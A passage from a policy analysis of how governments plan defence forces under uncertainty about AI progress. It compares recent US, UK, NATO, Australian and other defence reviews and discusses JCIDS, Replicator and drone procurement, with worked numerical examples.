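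The researchers compared their library with the British government's five worlds and found that every scenario could happen in at least two of them, which they take as a sign that the government can't dismiss the list. But most of the library could not happen in Slow Burn, and the scenarios fit Take-Off best. An official who thinks Slow Burn is likely has a fair reason to spend less on the list, so "at least two of five" is a low bar for calling a capability no-regret.

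### Twelve terrorism scenarios out of fifteen

Mengesha and colleagues base their warning about slanted libraries on an example from American homeland security. In the mid-2000s, US officials wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios for emergencies and used them to derive a Target Capabilities List of what the country should be able to do. Twelve of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism, which the researchers say skewed the list towards terrorist threats and away from others.

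Suppose officials rank capabilities by how many of 15 scenarios require them, and 12 of those scenarios are terrorist attacks. A capability required in every attack but no other emergency scores 12, while one required only in the other emergencies scores 3, even if those emergencies happen every year and the attacks almost never do. The officials who picked the scenarios have given terrorism four times the weight without anyone having to argue for it.

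The researchers say the scenarios also went on shaping the list long after the threats had changed. They want governments to review their own scenario libraries when agreed signposts appear, so that these do not become outdated in the same way.

Sampling on stated questions makes this kind of bias easier to spot, but someone still has to choose the classes. The library has no class for mass unemployment, which RAND's players discussed in 26 games, or for war between countries that both have advanced AI. A defence ministry that adopted the library unchanged would have no war scenarios. The closest scenario may be "Winning the AGI Race", a power-concentration scenario for which the raters found none of the 13 capabilities indispensable. The researchers suggest that either the list has a gap or the problem is not one for crisis response.

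### From crisis response to force structure

The pilot does not include a budget, which is part of Davis's definition of capability-based planning. Its externalities score measures the harm a capability does when a government uses it, but not the cost of having it ready. This matters less for crisis response, where many useful steps are agreements and legal powers that cost little. In defence, a country that buys bombers has less money for submarines, so few large purchases are no-regret choices.

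Ranking capabilities by breadth also suits emergencies better than war. In the hypothetical island defence, cargo aircraft would be useful in an invasion, a blockade, a long war and an earthquake, while anti-ship missiles matter mainly in the invasion. A rule that counts scenarios would rank the aircraft first, but of the two, only the missiles can sink the invasion fleet. An enemy that learns a country has favoured breadth can choose a war the country is not ready for. Pandemics can't exploit gaps in preparation this way, though criminals and terrorists can to some extent.

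The result about missing pieces probably carries over better. Davis made a similar point about American forces that had all the parts for a mission but had not practised combining them. The European players' request for independent ways to evaluate AI probably carries over better too, since a defence ministry would need them whichever forces it bought.

Mengesha and colleagues deliberately do not specify when a government should start paying for a capability. The European players wanted agreed thresholds for such decisions, but according to the paper, disagreement over whether a threshold has been crossed can block action, as it has in climate negotiations. Agreeing on thresholds in advance helps only if the signatories would interpret the same evidence the same way.

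Their "deployable" gate gives defence planners a partial way round this if they ask whether the country could still get each purchase after the warning arrives. Suppose a signpost gives three years' notice that an enemy's AI has become much better. A new version of a drone's software might take two months, a second production line for robotic aircraft two years, and a new class of submarine 12 years. The country can wait for the signpost before buying the software and, with less room for error, the production line. But it has to decide about the submarine now, while experts still disagree about AI.

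The gate removes the cheap and quick items from the list, which is useful when a committee has little time. It does not help planners choose between a submarine and a bomber if both would arrive too late.

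## How recent national defence reviews handle AI

Governments choose between weapons such as submarines and bombers through defence reviews, which set out the threats they expect and the forces they want, and through the budgets that follow. The United States, Britain and Australia have published reviews since 2024, and the Pentagon has issued a separate strategy for military AI. The table compares the public versions.

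| | US defence strategy, January 2026 | US military AI strategy, January 2026 | UK review, June 2025, and investment plan, June 2026 | Australian strategy, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat or scenario | China, but no public scenario | No country or war | Russia and China, a high-intensity war | China's build-up, the approaches to northern Australia |
| Capabilities | Missile defence and counter-drone systems, no force numbers | Seven AI projects | A long list with sums attached | Six broad effects and an investment programme |
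| View of AI | Useful in factories | Improving fast, with no end in sight | Useful now for drones and targeting | One of several technologies to develop with allies |
| Held in reserve | Nothing public | A reserve fund of unstated size | No separate sum in the headline totals | Projects planned but not yet approved |
| Next review | By January 2030 | Monthly progress reports | Plan ends in March 2030 | 2026, then every two years |

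### An American strategy without its scenario

The Trump administration released its National Defense Strategy on 23 January 2026. It puts homeland defence first, followed by deterring China, getting allies to do more and expanding the arms industry. According to DefenseScoop's *New U.S. defense strategy ‘barely mentions technology’* (2026), AI appears once, in a sentence about industrial production. The 2018 strategy referred to technology more than 20 times and the 2022 strategy more than 70 times.

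Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defence programme at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that the 2026 strategy's emphasis matters because the strategy sets priorities and priorities drive investment. She thinks the administration is betting that it can out-produce China, which has more shipyards, factories and workers. That would be a bad bet, but how often a strategy mentions a subject is a poor guide to spending on it. The 2022 strategy called climate change potentially catastrophic, but CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* finds that the Biden administration then requested only $3 billion to $5 billion a year for it. Two weeks before the 2026 strategy appeared, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the whole department to become an "AI-first" force.

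The 2026 US defence strategy still plans for two conflicts but gives the second one to allies, so that if the United States is fighting China, Europe defends itself against Russia. It has no figures for the size of the force, the mix of units or the budget, which is a bigger problem than what its text leaves out. The Bottom-Up Review of 1993 gave the forces needed for each regional war and explained how the Pentagon had calculated them, so outsiders could change an assumption and see how the total changed. Without a total in the 2026 strategy, they can't work out how many more bombers the Pentagon would need if AI improved China's air defences.

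The public strategy contains no planning scenario and does not mention Taiwan. Yet CSIS quotes classified guidance from March 2025 that reportedly made preventing a quick Chinese seizure of Taiwan, while defending the American homeland, the US defence department's "sole pacing scenario". If the quotation is accurate, the United States plans its forces around a scenario that its public strategy omits. Other governments may also plan from scenarios they do not publish, so a published review is weak evidence of which method a ministry uses.

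KCSI, a security research institute, explains that American law requires a classified strategy and that the public version is only an unclassified summary of it. Congress asked for the classified version because it thought the public reviews avoided trade-offs and hoped that secrecy would make officials more candid. CSIS could not tell whether the administration had produced one. Nobody outside the government can therefore judge whether the Taiwan scenario assumes China has the AI of 2026 or of 2035, or whether analysts have tried both. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold warning times and targets, but a weaker one to withhold force totals, which the Pentagon published in 1993.

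Golden Dome, the planned missile shield, shows how much a capability can vary when nobody states the standard it has to meet. The strategy calls for it to defeat large missile barrages and other advanced aerial attacks at a reasonable cost. CSIS reports outside cost estimates from $252 billion to $3.6 trillion over two decades, depending on how ambitious the system is. Congress has so far added $24.4 billion for air and missile defence of all kinds, about a tenth of the lowest estimate.

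Deployments don't always match the strategy's stated priorities. Homeland defence is the first priority, but CSIS calculates that its missions occupy less than 1% of American troops. The strategy's new emphasis on the Western Hemisphere has had a much larger effect on deployments. By December 2025 about a dozen warships were in the Caribbean, up from one or two a month, and they made up about 38% of the navy's strength at sea. CSIS finds that the strategy doesn't explain how forces the Pentagon is reshaping for a war in the Pacific can take on missions that need different ships and aircraft.

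The strategy also depends on allies being able to cope if two wars start at once. McBrien (2026), in *Trump Administration Releases 2026 National Defense Strategy*, points to a section on this "simultaneity problem", in which several opponents act together or take advantage of each other's wars. A congressional commission had already concluded that the similar construct in the 2022 strategy did not allow enough for it. If AI makes abrupt change possible in one region, an opponent in another will have less time to see its chance, but the Americans will also be distracted for less time, and nobody can say in advance which effect would be larger.

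The next strategy should arrive by January 2030, although a president who takes office in 2029 must publish one as soon as possible. On a four-year cycle, the next strategy comes an average of two years after a change that happens at a random moment. The 2014 review treated Russia as a possible partner as well as a threat, and Russia's occupation of Crimea soon overturned that view. Russia invaded Ukraine before the Biden administration had published its strategy, so the administration could delay and rewrite it. Neither review had named a signpost that would have reopened the plan.

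### Thirty days to field a new model

On 9 January, the Department of War (2026) issued Hegseth's strategy for military AI, a six-page memorandum. (The administration uses that name, but the legal name is still the Department of Defense.) The memorandum names no enemy, place or war. It lists seven "pace-setting projects", including a contest to find new ways of fighting with AI, AI agents for managing battles, better simulations, and a system that would give three million personnel access to leading AI models. The intended users of each project must give a first demonstration of it by 9 July 2026, and its leaders must show senior officials their progress every month.

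The list of projects resembles capability-based planning but lacks most of what makes the method useful. Hegseth does not state how well a force should perform any task, compare the projects with other uses of the money, or test them against cases in which they might fail. His targets are for speed, and the clearest is that the newest AI models should reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release.

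Suppose companies release a better model every 60 days and the Pentagon fields each one after 30. Units will then always use a model between 30 and 90 days old. Testers will have 30 days with each model before units get it, and their results will apply for the 60 days that units use it. If a weapons programme takes the 149 months GAO expects, companies will release about 75 models before its first unit is ready, so planners cannot sensibly write its requirements around any one model.

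The memorandum deals with this problem by requiring "modular" designs, in which an outside company can replace one component without help from the main contractor. This applies Davis's advice about standard bricks and pipes to software. It is probably the best hedge in the document, because it is useful whether AI improves quickly or slowly. If progress stalls, the 30-day rule will add little work because there will be few new models to install. The rule does not help with an abrupt advance that a company or a rival government keeps secret, because the 30 days start with a public release.

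Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which could mean agreement between offices or AI systems doing what their users intend. Either way, he makes one judgement for all systems, although the balance of risks differs between them. Suppose fielding a targeting system early gains 10 points if it works and loses 40 if it fails at a bad moment. Early fielding is then worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 20%. If software that drafts routine letters offered the same gain but lost only one point when it failed, early fielding would be worthwhile even with a 90% chance of failure.

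Testing is one of the "blockers" that Hegseth wants to remove, along with delays in contracting, hiring and data sharing. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in law, and some of those requirements are surely pointless. But the Pentagon can learn how an unreliable model behaves in the woods, in the dark or under jamming only by testing it in those conditions, and new models every month mean more testing.

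The memorandum also says that funding increases for AI systems should depend mainly on measures of their use and their effect on missions. A measure of use favours a writing assistant with a million users over mine-hunting software with 200, most of whom would not need it until a war. Measuring mission effect could correct this, if a wartime tool's effect can be measured in peacetime. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI will face a budget review by Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, the office that once built the Pentagon's detailed scenarios. But a force can learn from exercises without AI what it can still do when the AI fails, and planners can use them as a baseline for judging the AI.

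In the old scenario process, a drone swarm could appear in a scenario only after it had a doctrine. The memorandum improves on that process in one respect. Hegseth ordered each service chief and regional commander to appoint an official who would develop AI systems and ways of fighting at the same time. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, notes that both congressional armed services committees wanted teams to assess AI models to inform future force design. Such teams could tell force planners what the models can do.

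The memorandum sets up one reserve, the Joint Acceleration Reserve, which holds back money from ordinary budgets so that officials can move it to promising projects. Planners who expect surprises need something like this. The memorandum's public text does not give the reserve's size, and classified annexes cover further projects. A reserve of $100 million, for example, could keep an experiment going but not pay for a change in force structure.

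### Britain's list and Britain's money

According to the House of Lords Library, Britain's Strategic Defence Review, published on 2 June 2025, concluded that the assumptions behind defence planning since the Cold War were no longer good enough and that Britain must be ready to fight and win a high-intensity war. The government accepted all 62 recommendations, as the BBC's *Defence plan will ensure UK is ready for war, minister says* reports, and the defence secretary named Russia and China among the threats.

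The review publicly names a threat in general terms and then lists what the forces should have. The summary, *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025), includes drone swarms for the army, autonomous fighters for the air force, up to £1 billion for homeland air and missile defence, and £15 billion for nuclear warheads. Up to £1 billion would go to a "Digital Targeting Web" in 2027, which would connect sensors and weapons across the services. Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, an analysis for the law firm Burges Salmon, reads the review as treating AI as fundamental to modern warfare, with decisions at "machine speed". The review therefore relies on the forces being able to absorb the technology, which Danzig thinks is the hard part.

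The review also promises an army that is ten times more lethal. A military capability needs a task, a standard and conditions, and "ten times more lethal" specifies none of them. Suppose it meant that each shooter in Davis's halting model destroyed 40 vehicles a day instead of four. In the good case, the attacking army's advance would fall from 105 km to about 43 km, well inside the 100 km goal. In the bad case, where the defenders spend five days suppressing air defences, the advance would fall from 635 km to about 382 km, still nearly four times the goal.

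On 30 June 2026, almost 13 months after the review, the UK Ministry of Defence published *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), which sets out how ministers will pay for the review. The plan puts spending at £298 billion over four years, £15 billion more than earlier estimates, according to Breaking Defense's *Drones, fighters, armored vehicles* (2026). Janes' *UK DIP 2026* (2026) breaks this down into £125 billion of capital spending, which includes equipment, and about £173 billion of day-to-day spending.

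The plan gives autonomous systems about £5 billion, which is 1.7% of all spending and at most 4% of capital spending. *UK DIP 2026*, a report by Jennings on combat aircraft, puts design and development funding for a single crewed fighter programme, GCAP, at £8.6 billion over the same years. The army's share of more than £20 billion covers armoured vehicles as well as AI, missiles and drones. An official told Janes that "we're spending like crazy" on three of the armoured vehicles.

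The budget fits a force that adds drones to the existing plan better than one that replaces crewed equipment with them. Britain may still be serious about autonomy, because drones cost much less than fighters, and £5 billion would buy 50,000 drones at £100,000 each. Some of the AI will also be inside the fighters and armoured vehicles, and the total for autonomous systems does not include it. Compared with the invented forces in the regret table, Britain is buying something between the crewed-heavy force and the mixed one, and the mixed force did well there only while its radio links worked.

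In 2025 the UK government announced £5 billion, of which more than £4 billion was for autonomous systems and nearly £1 billion for laser and other directed-energy weapons, to be spent within the Parliament. In June 2026 the UK government (2026) promised more than £5 billion for drones alone, over the four years of the investment plan. The amount for autonomous systems may well have risen, but the figures do not show by how much because they cover different periods.

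The review also set a target of spending at least 10% of the equipment budget on innovative technologies, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Such a target protects funding for new ideas, which usually lose out to the services' favourite programmes. But it measures spending, so officials can meet it by relabelling an existing project as innovative, which would be harder with a target for finding submarines or shooting down drones.

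Existing commitments limit how much the plan could change. Dods Political Intelligence's *The Defence Investment Plan* says the ministry had gone three years without a detailed investment plan, and the National Audit Office had found a £16.9 billion gap between the cost of the equipment the ministry wanted and the money available. The extra £15 billion could close that gap, since it covers four years and the gap covers ten, but money used for that can't also pay for new AI systems.

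The published totals include no separate reserve, since capital and day-to-day spending account for all £298 billion. The plan may still leave some room to change course, because capital spending rises from £26.6 billion in the first year to £34.5 billion in the last, and more than half of it comes after March 2028. The Starmer government, which published the plan, left office in the same year, so its successors will decide how to use any such room.

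One choice in the plan does rest on a view of AI's future. The government gives priority to British AI and autonomous technology, while working with allies. Of the Government Office for Science's five worlds, this priority makes most sense in Transformation Economy, where Britain depends more on the United States. In Open Frontier, where many countries have models close to the best, Britain could buy what it needed from several suppliers, and paying extra for a British supplier would be harder to justify.

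### How NATO divides up a requirement

Britain and 31 other countries also plan together through the NATO Defence Planning Process, which runs in a four-year cycle and has five steps:

1. Governments agree political guidance on how many operations, and how large, the alliance should be able to carry out.
2. NATO's military commands work out the minimum forces this requires, using a set of planning scenarios.
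3. NATO staff divide the requirement into targets for each country.
4. NATO helps countries to meet their targets, often by buying or training together.
5. NATO reviews the results.

NATO's defence planning process needs scenarios to produce its list of capabilities. A country can argue about its capability targets but cannot veto them if all the other members agree. In June 2025, defence ministers approved new targets derived from NATO's plans for defending its territory, in which Russia is the main threat. Each country's targets are secret, as are the scenarios behind them.

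Targets that count units also depend on a forecast about AI. Suppose the scenarios require 30 air-defence batteries and the allies have 18, so NATO asks its members for 12 more. If AI then doubles the number of drones each battery can shoot down, NATO needs only 15 batteries, fewer than the allies already have. If cheap AI guidance instead lets the enemy send twice as many drones and the batteries do not improve, NATO needs 60 and is 42 short. A target for the number of drones the alliance must stop in a day would remain usable in both cases, although planners would have to revise it if the enemy's numbers changed.

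NATO knows its cycle is slow for software. In June 2025 the allies also agreed to try to adopt new technologies within 24 months. That is much faster than most weapons programmes, but Hegseth's rule for AI models allows only about a month. NATO's deadline also covers hardware, but an American unit and a European one could easily be using models released two years apart in the same battle.

### Australia and Canada

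Australia's National Defence Strategy of April 2024 replaced a "balanced" force, built to handle many kinds of contingency, with a "focused" force designed for the most serious risk. It also adopted a strategy of denial, which means stopping an enemy from projecting power against Australia through its northern approaches. The force must achieve six effects, including holding an enemy's forces at risk, constantly monitoring the region, and sustaining a long fight.

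This combines the two methods. The strategy describes a region and, fairly openly, a country, but the effects it seeks would still apply if either changed. It mostly leaves open how to achieve them, so a new AI system for finding ships can compete with a patrol aircraft to achieve the same effect. The weakness, as with any broad task, is that an official cannot tell from "hold an enemy's forces at risk" whether to buy missiles or submarines. That choice depends on scenarios that the government does not publish.

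Australia set out its funding alongside its strategy, unlike Britain. The government planned to invest A$330 billion over ten years and separated approved projects from those that were only planned. The unapproved projects are the closest thing the programme has to a reserve, because the government can still drop them. It will lose much of that freedom once the largest of them, including the nuclear-powered submarines, go ahead.

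Australia also reviews its strategy every two years, and a successor followed in 2026. Two years is a short interval for a defence ministry, but the length of software task that the best models could complete grew 180-fold between March 2024, a month before the first strategy, and February 2026. A scenario built on the March 2024 figure would have been far out of date by the first scheduled review.

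The shorter cycle is still better than a four-year one, and Australia particularly needs it because its government no longer assumes ten years' warning of a major attack. With that much warning, a country could have waited for an AI signpost and then started many weapons programmes with a fair chance of finishing them. Without it, Australia has to buy weapons that take a long time to acquire before the signpost appears.

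Canada also plans by capability and uses scenarios to do so. Its planners take a set of possible operations, break each into tasks, and judge how well the planned force would carry them out. Because the process uses both scenarios and capabilities, the argument about method is largely about how much weight to give a few named threats.

The Canadian command that runs military operations asked researchers at the Strategic Analysis Network to compare regional, global and threat-based approaches to planning and draw lessons for Canada. Because the command deals with today's adversaries, it has more reason than most offices to want plans that name them. The network traces Canada's method to the American defence review of 2001, which adopted capability-based planning. NATO and the other Five Eyes countries (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) followed. The United States has since gone back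 to a single pacing scenario, at least in its reported secret guidance, but its allies still use the vocabulary of capability-based planning.

The argument for going back to named threats is partly about persuasion. Les Aspin, President Clinton's first defence secretary, opposed capability-based planning because he thought he needed a threat to convince Congress and the public to pay for defence. That argument is at least as strong in Canada, which has long spent less on defence than its allies wanted. A small force also can't cover a wide range of challenges, and naming one or two enemies makes it easier for planners to say no to the rest.

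Hicks and Davis would reply that capability-based planning has always included threats, and Canada's scenarios support this. Canada already takes Russia into account through its NATO targets. Planners can name threats without planning for only one of them. According to the Strategic Analysis Network, the American review of 1997 considered 45 scenarios, including two big wars at nearly the same time, an attack by an unidentified regional power and small peace operations.

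Aspin's point about persuasion still holds despite that reply, but it concerns how a government wins support for its plan. Canada's 2024 defence policy promised C$73 billion over 20 years, with only C$8.1 billion in the first five. In June 2025 a new government added more than C$9 billion for a single year. Russia's war and American pressure probably did more to cause that increase than any planning method could have.

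AI weakens the case for naming threats because a Canadian planner who knows the enemy is Russia still doesn't know what AI Russia will have in 2040. Naming the enemy therefore removes less of the uncertainty than it did when Soviet tanks took ten years to change. But AI also strengthens the case, because Russia's geography, bases and alliances will change slowly, and a planner who studies them will learn things about the Arctic that no list of general tasks would reveal. The sensible course is to fix the place and the enemy in a few scenarios and vary the AI.

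### France, Japan and RAND's comparisons

France's 2025 strategic review warns of a major war in Europe by 2030, in which French forces would fight and France would face sabotage and cyberattacks. Such a close date makes AI easier to plan for, because only systems that exist or nearly exist can matter by then. This helps much less in planning a new aircraft carrier, which will enter service after 2030 and be used for decades.

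Japan's 2022 defence strategy is close to the American formula of 2001. It directs planners to look at opponents' capabilities and new ways of fighting, and it lists seven areas to strengthen, including uncrewed systems. Japan planned to spend about ¥43 trillion over the five years to March 2028, of which about ¥1 trillion, or 2.3%, was for uncrewed systems. Britain's share for autonomous systems is roughly similar at 1.7%, though the two countries count different things under those headings. Neither government is making its force depend mainly on autonomy.

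RAND's *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution in Comparative Organizations* (Young, McKernan and colleagues, 2024) compares how governments turn such strategies into programmes, covering defence budgeting in France, Germany, Japan, Singapore and Sweden. The study grew out of concern in Congress that the Pentagon was too slow and inflexible to keep up with adversaries and technology. RAND has since extended the approach in *Defense Requirements Planning in Comparative Organizations*, a set of case studies on how allies and adversaries decide what their forces need.

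Comparisons like these can show an American official that another way of working is possible, but they are weaker evidence that it would work in Washington. A country that buys a few dozen aircraft has fewer services, factories and legislators to satisfy than one that buys thousands. RAND also has a stake in the subject. *Modernizing the Department of Defense Requirements Process* describes how RAND helped the Pentagon team that examined the old requirements process and found a clear consensus that the process could not keep pace with technology.

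The comparison with China could be the most useful, but it is the least advanced. In *A Comparative Analysis of Choices and Trade-Offs in U.S. Department of Defense*, Predd, Peters and colleagues (2026) propose a way to compare matched pairs of American and Chinese weapons programmes and test competing explanations of each side's choices, but they do not yet report results. For example, if a Chinese drone entered service four years before a similar American one but with half the range, that would suggest China had traded performance for time. One pair could not show whether this was a policy or an accident, and China does not publish the requirements its engineers started from.

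## Buying AI-enabled forces before requirements are fixed

Defence reviews assume that a government first decides what it needs and then buys it. Some planners would partly reverse that order. They would buy small batches of equipment, give them to units early and replace them often, changing the requirement as the units learn.

### Danzig's case for expecting to be wrong

Danzig's *Driving in the Dark* (2011) made the case for this well before anyone was planning around today's AI. He thinks people will always predict, defence ministries more than most, much as drivers go faster than their headlights allow. He asks planners to assume that their long-term predictions will probably prove wrong, however credible they look now. He considers it good practice to test plans against a range of scenarios, but thinks this only helps to evaluate a strategy that someone has already thought of.

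He recommends five strategies:

1. Decide faster, and put off the decisions that can wait, such as the choice of software.
2. Build factories that can switch to a different product, as car plants and chip foundries do.
3. Prefer adaptable equipment, such as the roomy B-52 bomber, to equipment for a narrow job, such as the F-22 fighter.
4. Buy more equipment for short service.
5. Pay for competing designs and drop the ones that do badly.

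Faster delivery and shorter service lives reduce how far ahead planners have to predict. A ship that takes 12 years to deliver and serves for 30 must suit conditions 12 to 42 years after planners write its requirement. A drone that takes two years to deliver and serves for five must suit conditions only two to seven years ahead.

Equipment with a short service life costs more per year. Suppose a crewed aircraft costs $90 million and lasts 30 years, or $3 million a year, while drones that do the same job cost $18 million and last five years, or $3.6 million a year. Both lose some military value every year as enemies adapt, but each new batch of drones starts at full value. The table shows the average military value that the same money buys over 30 years, with a new crewed aircraft scored at 100.

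| Value lost each year | Crewed aircraft | Drones replaced every five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87 | 82 |
| 1.5% | 81 | 81 |
| 3% | 67 | 78 |
| 5% | 52 | 75 |

The drones are the better buy if equipment loses more than about 1.5% of its value each year. An official therefore needs to know only whether AI will make today's equipment lose value faster than that, not what AI will do in 2045. The calculation assumes each new batch is as effective against the enemy of its day as the first was, and it leaves out the cost of designing six generations of drone.

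Danzig's main example is the MRAP, an armoured truck that protects its crew from roadside bombs. These bombs caused between 50% and 80% of American deaths in Iraq from the summer of 2005 to the spring of 2008. All the main types of bomb had appeared by 2004 or 2005, but the Pentagon did not act on the request for MRAPs until late 2007. Danzig concludes that the Pentagon needs a second, much faster way of buying things for emergencies.

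The example supports faster buying but is weaker evidence about prediction, because by 2005 nobody needed to predict the bombs. Danzig cites a National Defense University study that blames the delay on the services, which did not want a vehicle useful only in a kind of war they hoped would end soon. Even in a fast system, officials can delay buying something they don't want.

The MRAP is better evidence for buying competing designs. The Army wanted a vehicle of about 18 tonnes for Iraq, while the Marines wanted one closer to seven tonnes, which their helicopters could lift. A planner looking for efficiency in 2005 would have picked one design, but the lighter vehicles became valuable when commanders in Afghanistan needed something that could cross rough ground.

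The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) supported Danzig's paper, and several of the programmes he praises are DARPA's. He also thanks Davis, Lempert and Popper for their comments, so his agreement with RAND about deep uncertainty is not independent confirmation.

### Capability-based planning becomes a procedure

The Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), which decided what American weapons had to do, was one of the slow systems Danzig had in mind. It began with a March 2002 request from Rumsfeld for other ways to evaluate requirements, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved it on 24 June 2003, according to *A New Look at Requirements*, an article from the Association of the United States Army. Matthews (2004) wrote in *The New Joint Capabilities Integration Development System (JCIDS) and Its Potential Impacts* that JCIDS reversed the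 old system, in which each service drew up its own requirements from the threats it saw. Joint officials would now start from the capabilities the whole force needed.

The procedure, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System* (2004), began with three studies. In the island example, they would work like this:

1. The functional area analysis lists the tasks, with conditions and standards. Here the task is to stop an invasion fleet, the condition is ten days' warning, and the standard is 80 transports sunk during a two-day crossing.
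2. The functional needs analysis compares those tasks with the forces the country has or has already planned. It finds a gap of six bombers and 175 missiles.
3. The functional solution analysis looks for ways to close the gap, including changes to training, organisation or bases as well as new equipment.

A service that still wanted new equipment then wrote a series of documents in a required format, and a council of senior officers approved the most important ones.

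On paper, JCIDS was close to Davis's method. Planning scenarios were among its inputs, and the 2004 instruction required officials to fit their priorities to the expected budget. In practice the link to money was weak. In Breaking Defense (2025), a critic who co-wrote the report *Required to Fail* called the separation of needs from resources the system's worst fault. Davis had included a budget in his definition because planners who never have to give anything up can approve every capability gap. The failure of JCIDS is therefore weak evidence against capability-based planning as he described it.

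An early case suggests the reviews were also easy to pass. Matthews quotes the journalist Sandra Irwin, who wrote in 2004 that the Navy's littoral combat ship had passed without difficulty, although critics in Congress thought the Navy had justified it poorly. Irwin expected the services to keep the real power, because they own their programmes and have to defend them in Congress.

### The Pentagon abolishes JCIDS

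On 20 August 2025, Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the end of JCIDS (Breaking Defense, 2025). They wanted to field new technology faster, bring in industry earlier, and connect requirements to budgets. *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (Office of the Secretary of War, 2025), a version of the order dated 7 November, sets out what replaces JCIDS.

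The council of senior officers stops approving each service's requirements, except where the law demands it. Instead, it lists "Key Operational Problems" and ranks them every year. A new board, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, takes the top-ranked problems and recommends where money should go, including from the Joint Acceleration Reserve. A new experimentation office shows the problems to companies and tests their ideas with the forces. Where the law still requires a joint review, the Joint Staff has 15 days to finish it, with one round of comments.

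The key operational problems resemble Davis's short list of operational challenges, so the Pentagon has kept part of capability-based planning while dropping its best-known procedure. But ranking problems is a poor way to divide money. If a $2 billion purchase for the first problem gains ten points on a scorecard like Davis's, and a $100 million purchase for the fourth gains three, the cheaper purchase gains six times as much per dollar. The new board could correct for this by recommending that programmes be started or ended, but it can interfere with a single service's requirement only "by exception".

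Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* describes the change as returning control of requirements to the services after 22 years of joint control. Danzig would probably welcome part of that, because services with different ideas about war buy different things. The 2004 instruction told officials to look for redundant capabilities, but Danzig sees some redundancy as insurance.

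But the Pentagon created JCIDS because the services' equipment often did not work together, and that problem persists. In *Accelerating the Fielding of Capabilities for Combatant Commands*, a paper from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, Tran (2026) finds that regional commanders still depend on other offices to meet their joint needs and often get a single service's solution, with integration as an afterthought. Tran proposes letting commanders direct the money for the problems in their own regions. That would help current commanders, but it could worsen the old conflict between preparing for current war plans and building future forces.

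### The first year without it

GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026, compares the services' reform plans with the practices of leading companies. The plans would give users and other interested parties a say in decisions. They fall short on iterative development, in which engineers build a basic version and improve it using feedback from users, and on letting managers make trade-offs between related programmes. GAO attributes this to some hesitancy within the services about giving managers that power, and to the difficulty of coordinating requirements, budgets and purchasing after decades of handling them separately.

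The budget is a large part of that difficulty. In *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (June 2026), an earlier report with the same title, GAO says that programmes have to secure long-term funding before they know what the military needs. A manager who has promised Congress a particular aircraft for ten years can't easily replace it with something else after two. GAO has recommended since 2022 that the Pentagon rewrite its purchasing and testing policies around iterative development, but found in 2026 that the Pentagon had not fully done so.

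GAO assessed plans, so it cannot say whether weapons will arrive sooner. A programme that started on the day JCIDS ended would normally reach its first units in 2037, which means any evidence that ending JCIDS has sped up a major weapon is years away. The effect on smaller purchases can be tested sooner.

### Replicator

In August 2023 Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, which planned to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems, in the air, at sea and elsewhere, within 18 to 24 months. The justification combined a named opponent with a general capability. China had more ships, missiles and people, and American forces needed a way to match that mass without building as many ships.

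The Pentagon planned to spend $1 billion on the first two years of Replicator (Robertson, 2024, *Pentagon says $1 billion planned for first two years of Replicator*). Ten days after that report, the initiative received $200 million in the defence spending bill (Albon, 2024, *Replicator gets $200 million in newly released defense spending bill*). This was far less than Hicks had predicted that month, though the Pentagon might get the rest by another route. Under the planned budget, 3,000 systems would have cost about $330,000 each, including any software, which is too much for them to be the hobby drones that both sides fly in Ukraine.

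By August 2024 the Pentagon had awarded contracts for 30 hardware and software efforts (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon begins awarding contracts for next round of Replicator*). Replicator assumed that drones from different companies could soon cooperate with little human control, and that they would keep doing so under jamming. Its first weapons included the Switchblade 600, a small, human-operated attack drone that was already in production. Buyers who must deliver within two years will mostly choose existing products, and the harder software tends to come later.

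According to American press reports, hundreds of systems rather than thousands had been delivered by the August 2025 deadline. The administration had changed by then, and Robertson (2025), in *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*, had already asked whether the initiative would survive. The Pentagon later moved the work to a new autonomous warfare group under Special Operations Command.

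Replicator missed its target, but the Pentagon got some drones to units in two years, about a sixth of the time a major weapon takes. Danzig wants officials to start more programmes than they can keep, compare them and cancel the weakest. Replicator is harder to defend as an experiment of that kind, because no public comparison shows which of the 30 efforts worked, and outsiders cannot tell whether its successors inherited the best ones.

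### Drones for the Middle East

The Pentagon has since bought in much larger numbers. Its unmanned-systems office delivered more than 25,000 systems to Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, in 2026 for about $782 million, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026), a summary of an official release. More than 24,000 of them defend against drones, about 1,300 are attack drones that destroy themselves on impact, and just over 100 are sea drones.

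The average price is about $31,000, a tenth of the Replicator figure, but the comparison means little because the two programmes bought different things. The number of attack drones is the better figure to compare with Replicator's target of thousands, and it is still fairly small.

The military specifically needed to protect deployed troops from drones and to strike targets without using missiles that cost millions. Neither task requires an autonomous swarm. An attack drone can fly to a fixed building with little autonomy, which may be why this purchase went faster. The purchase also had a head start. Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) notes that Central Command announced the first American squadron of such drones in the region in December 2025. One of its drones, called LUCAS, took off from the deck of a littoral combat ship, the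 class that had passed through JCIDS so easily. Nobody designed the ship for that, which slightly supports Danzig's preference for equipment with room for other uses.

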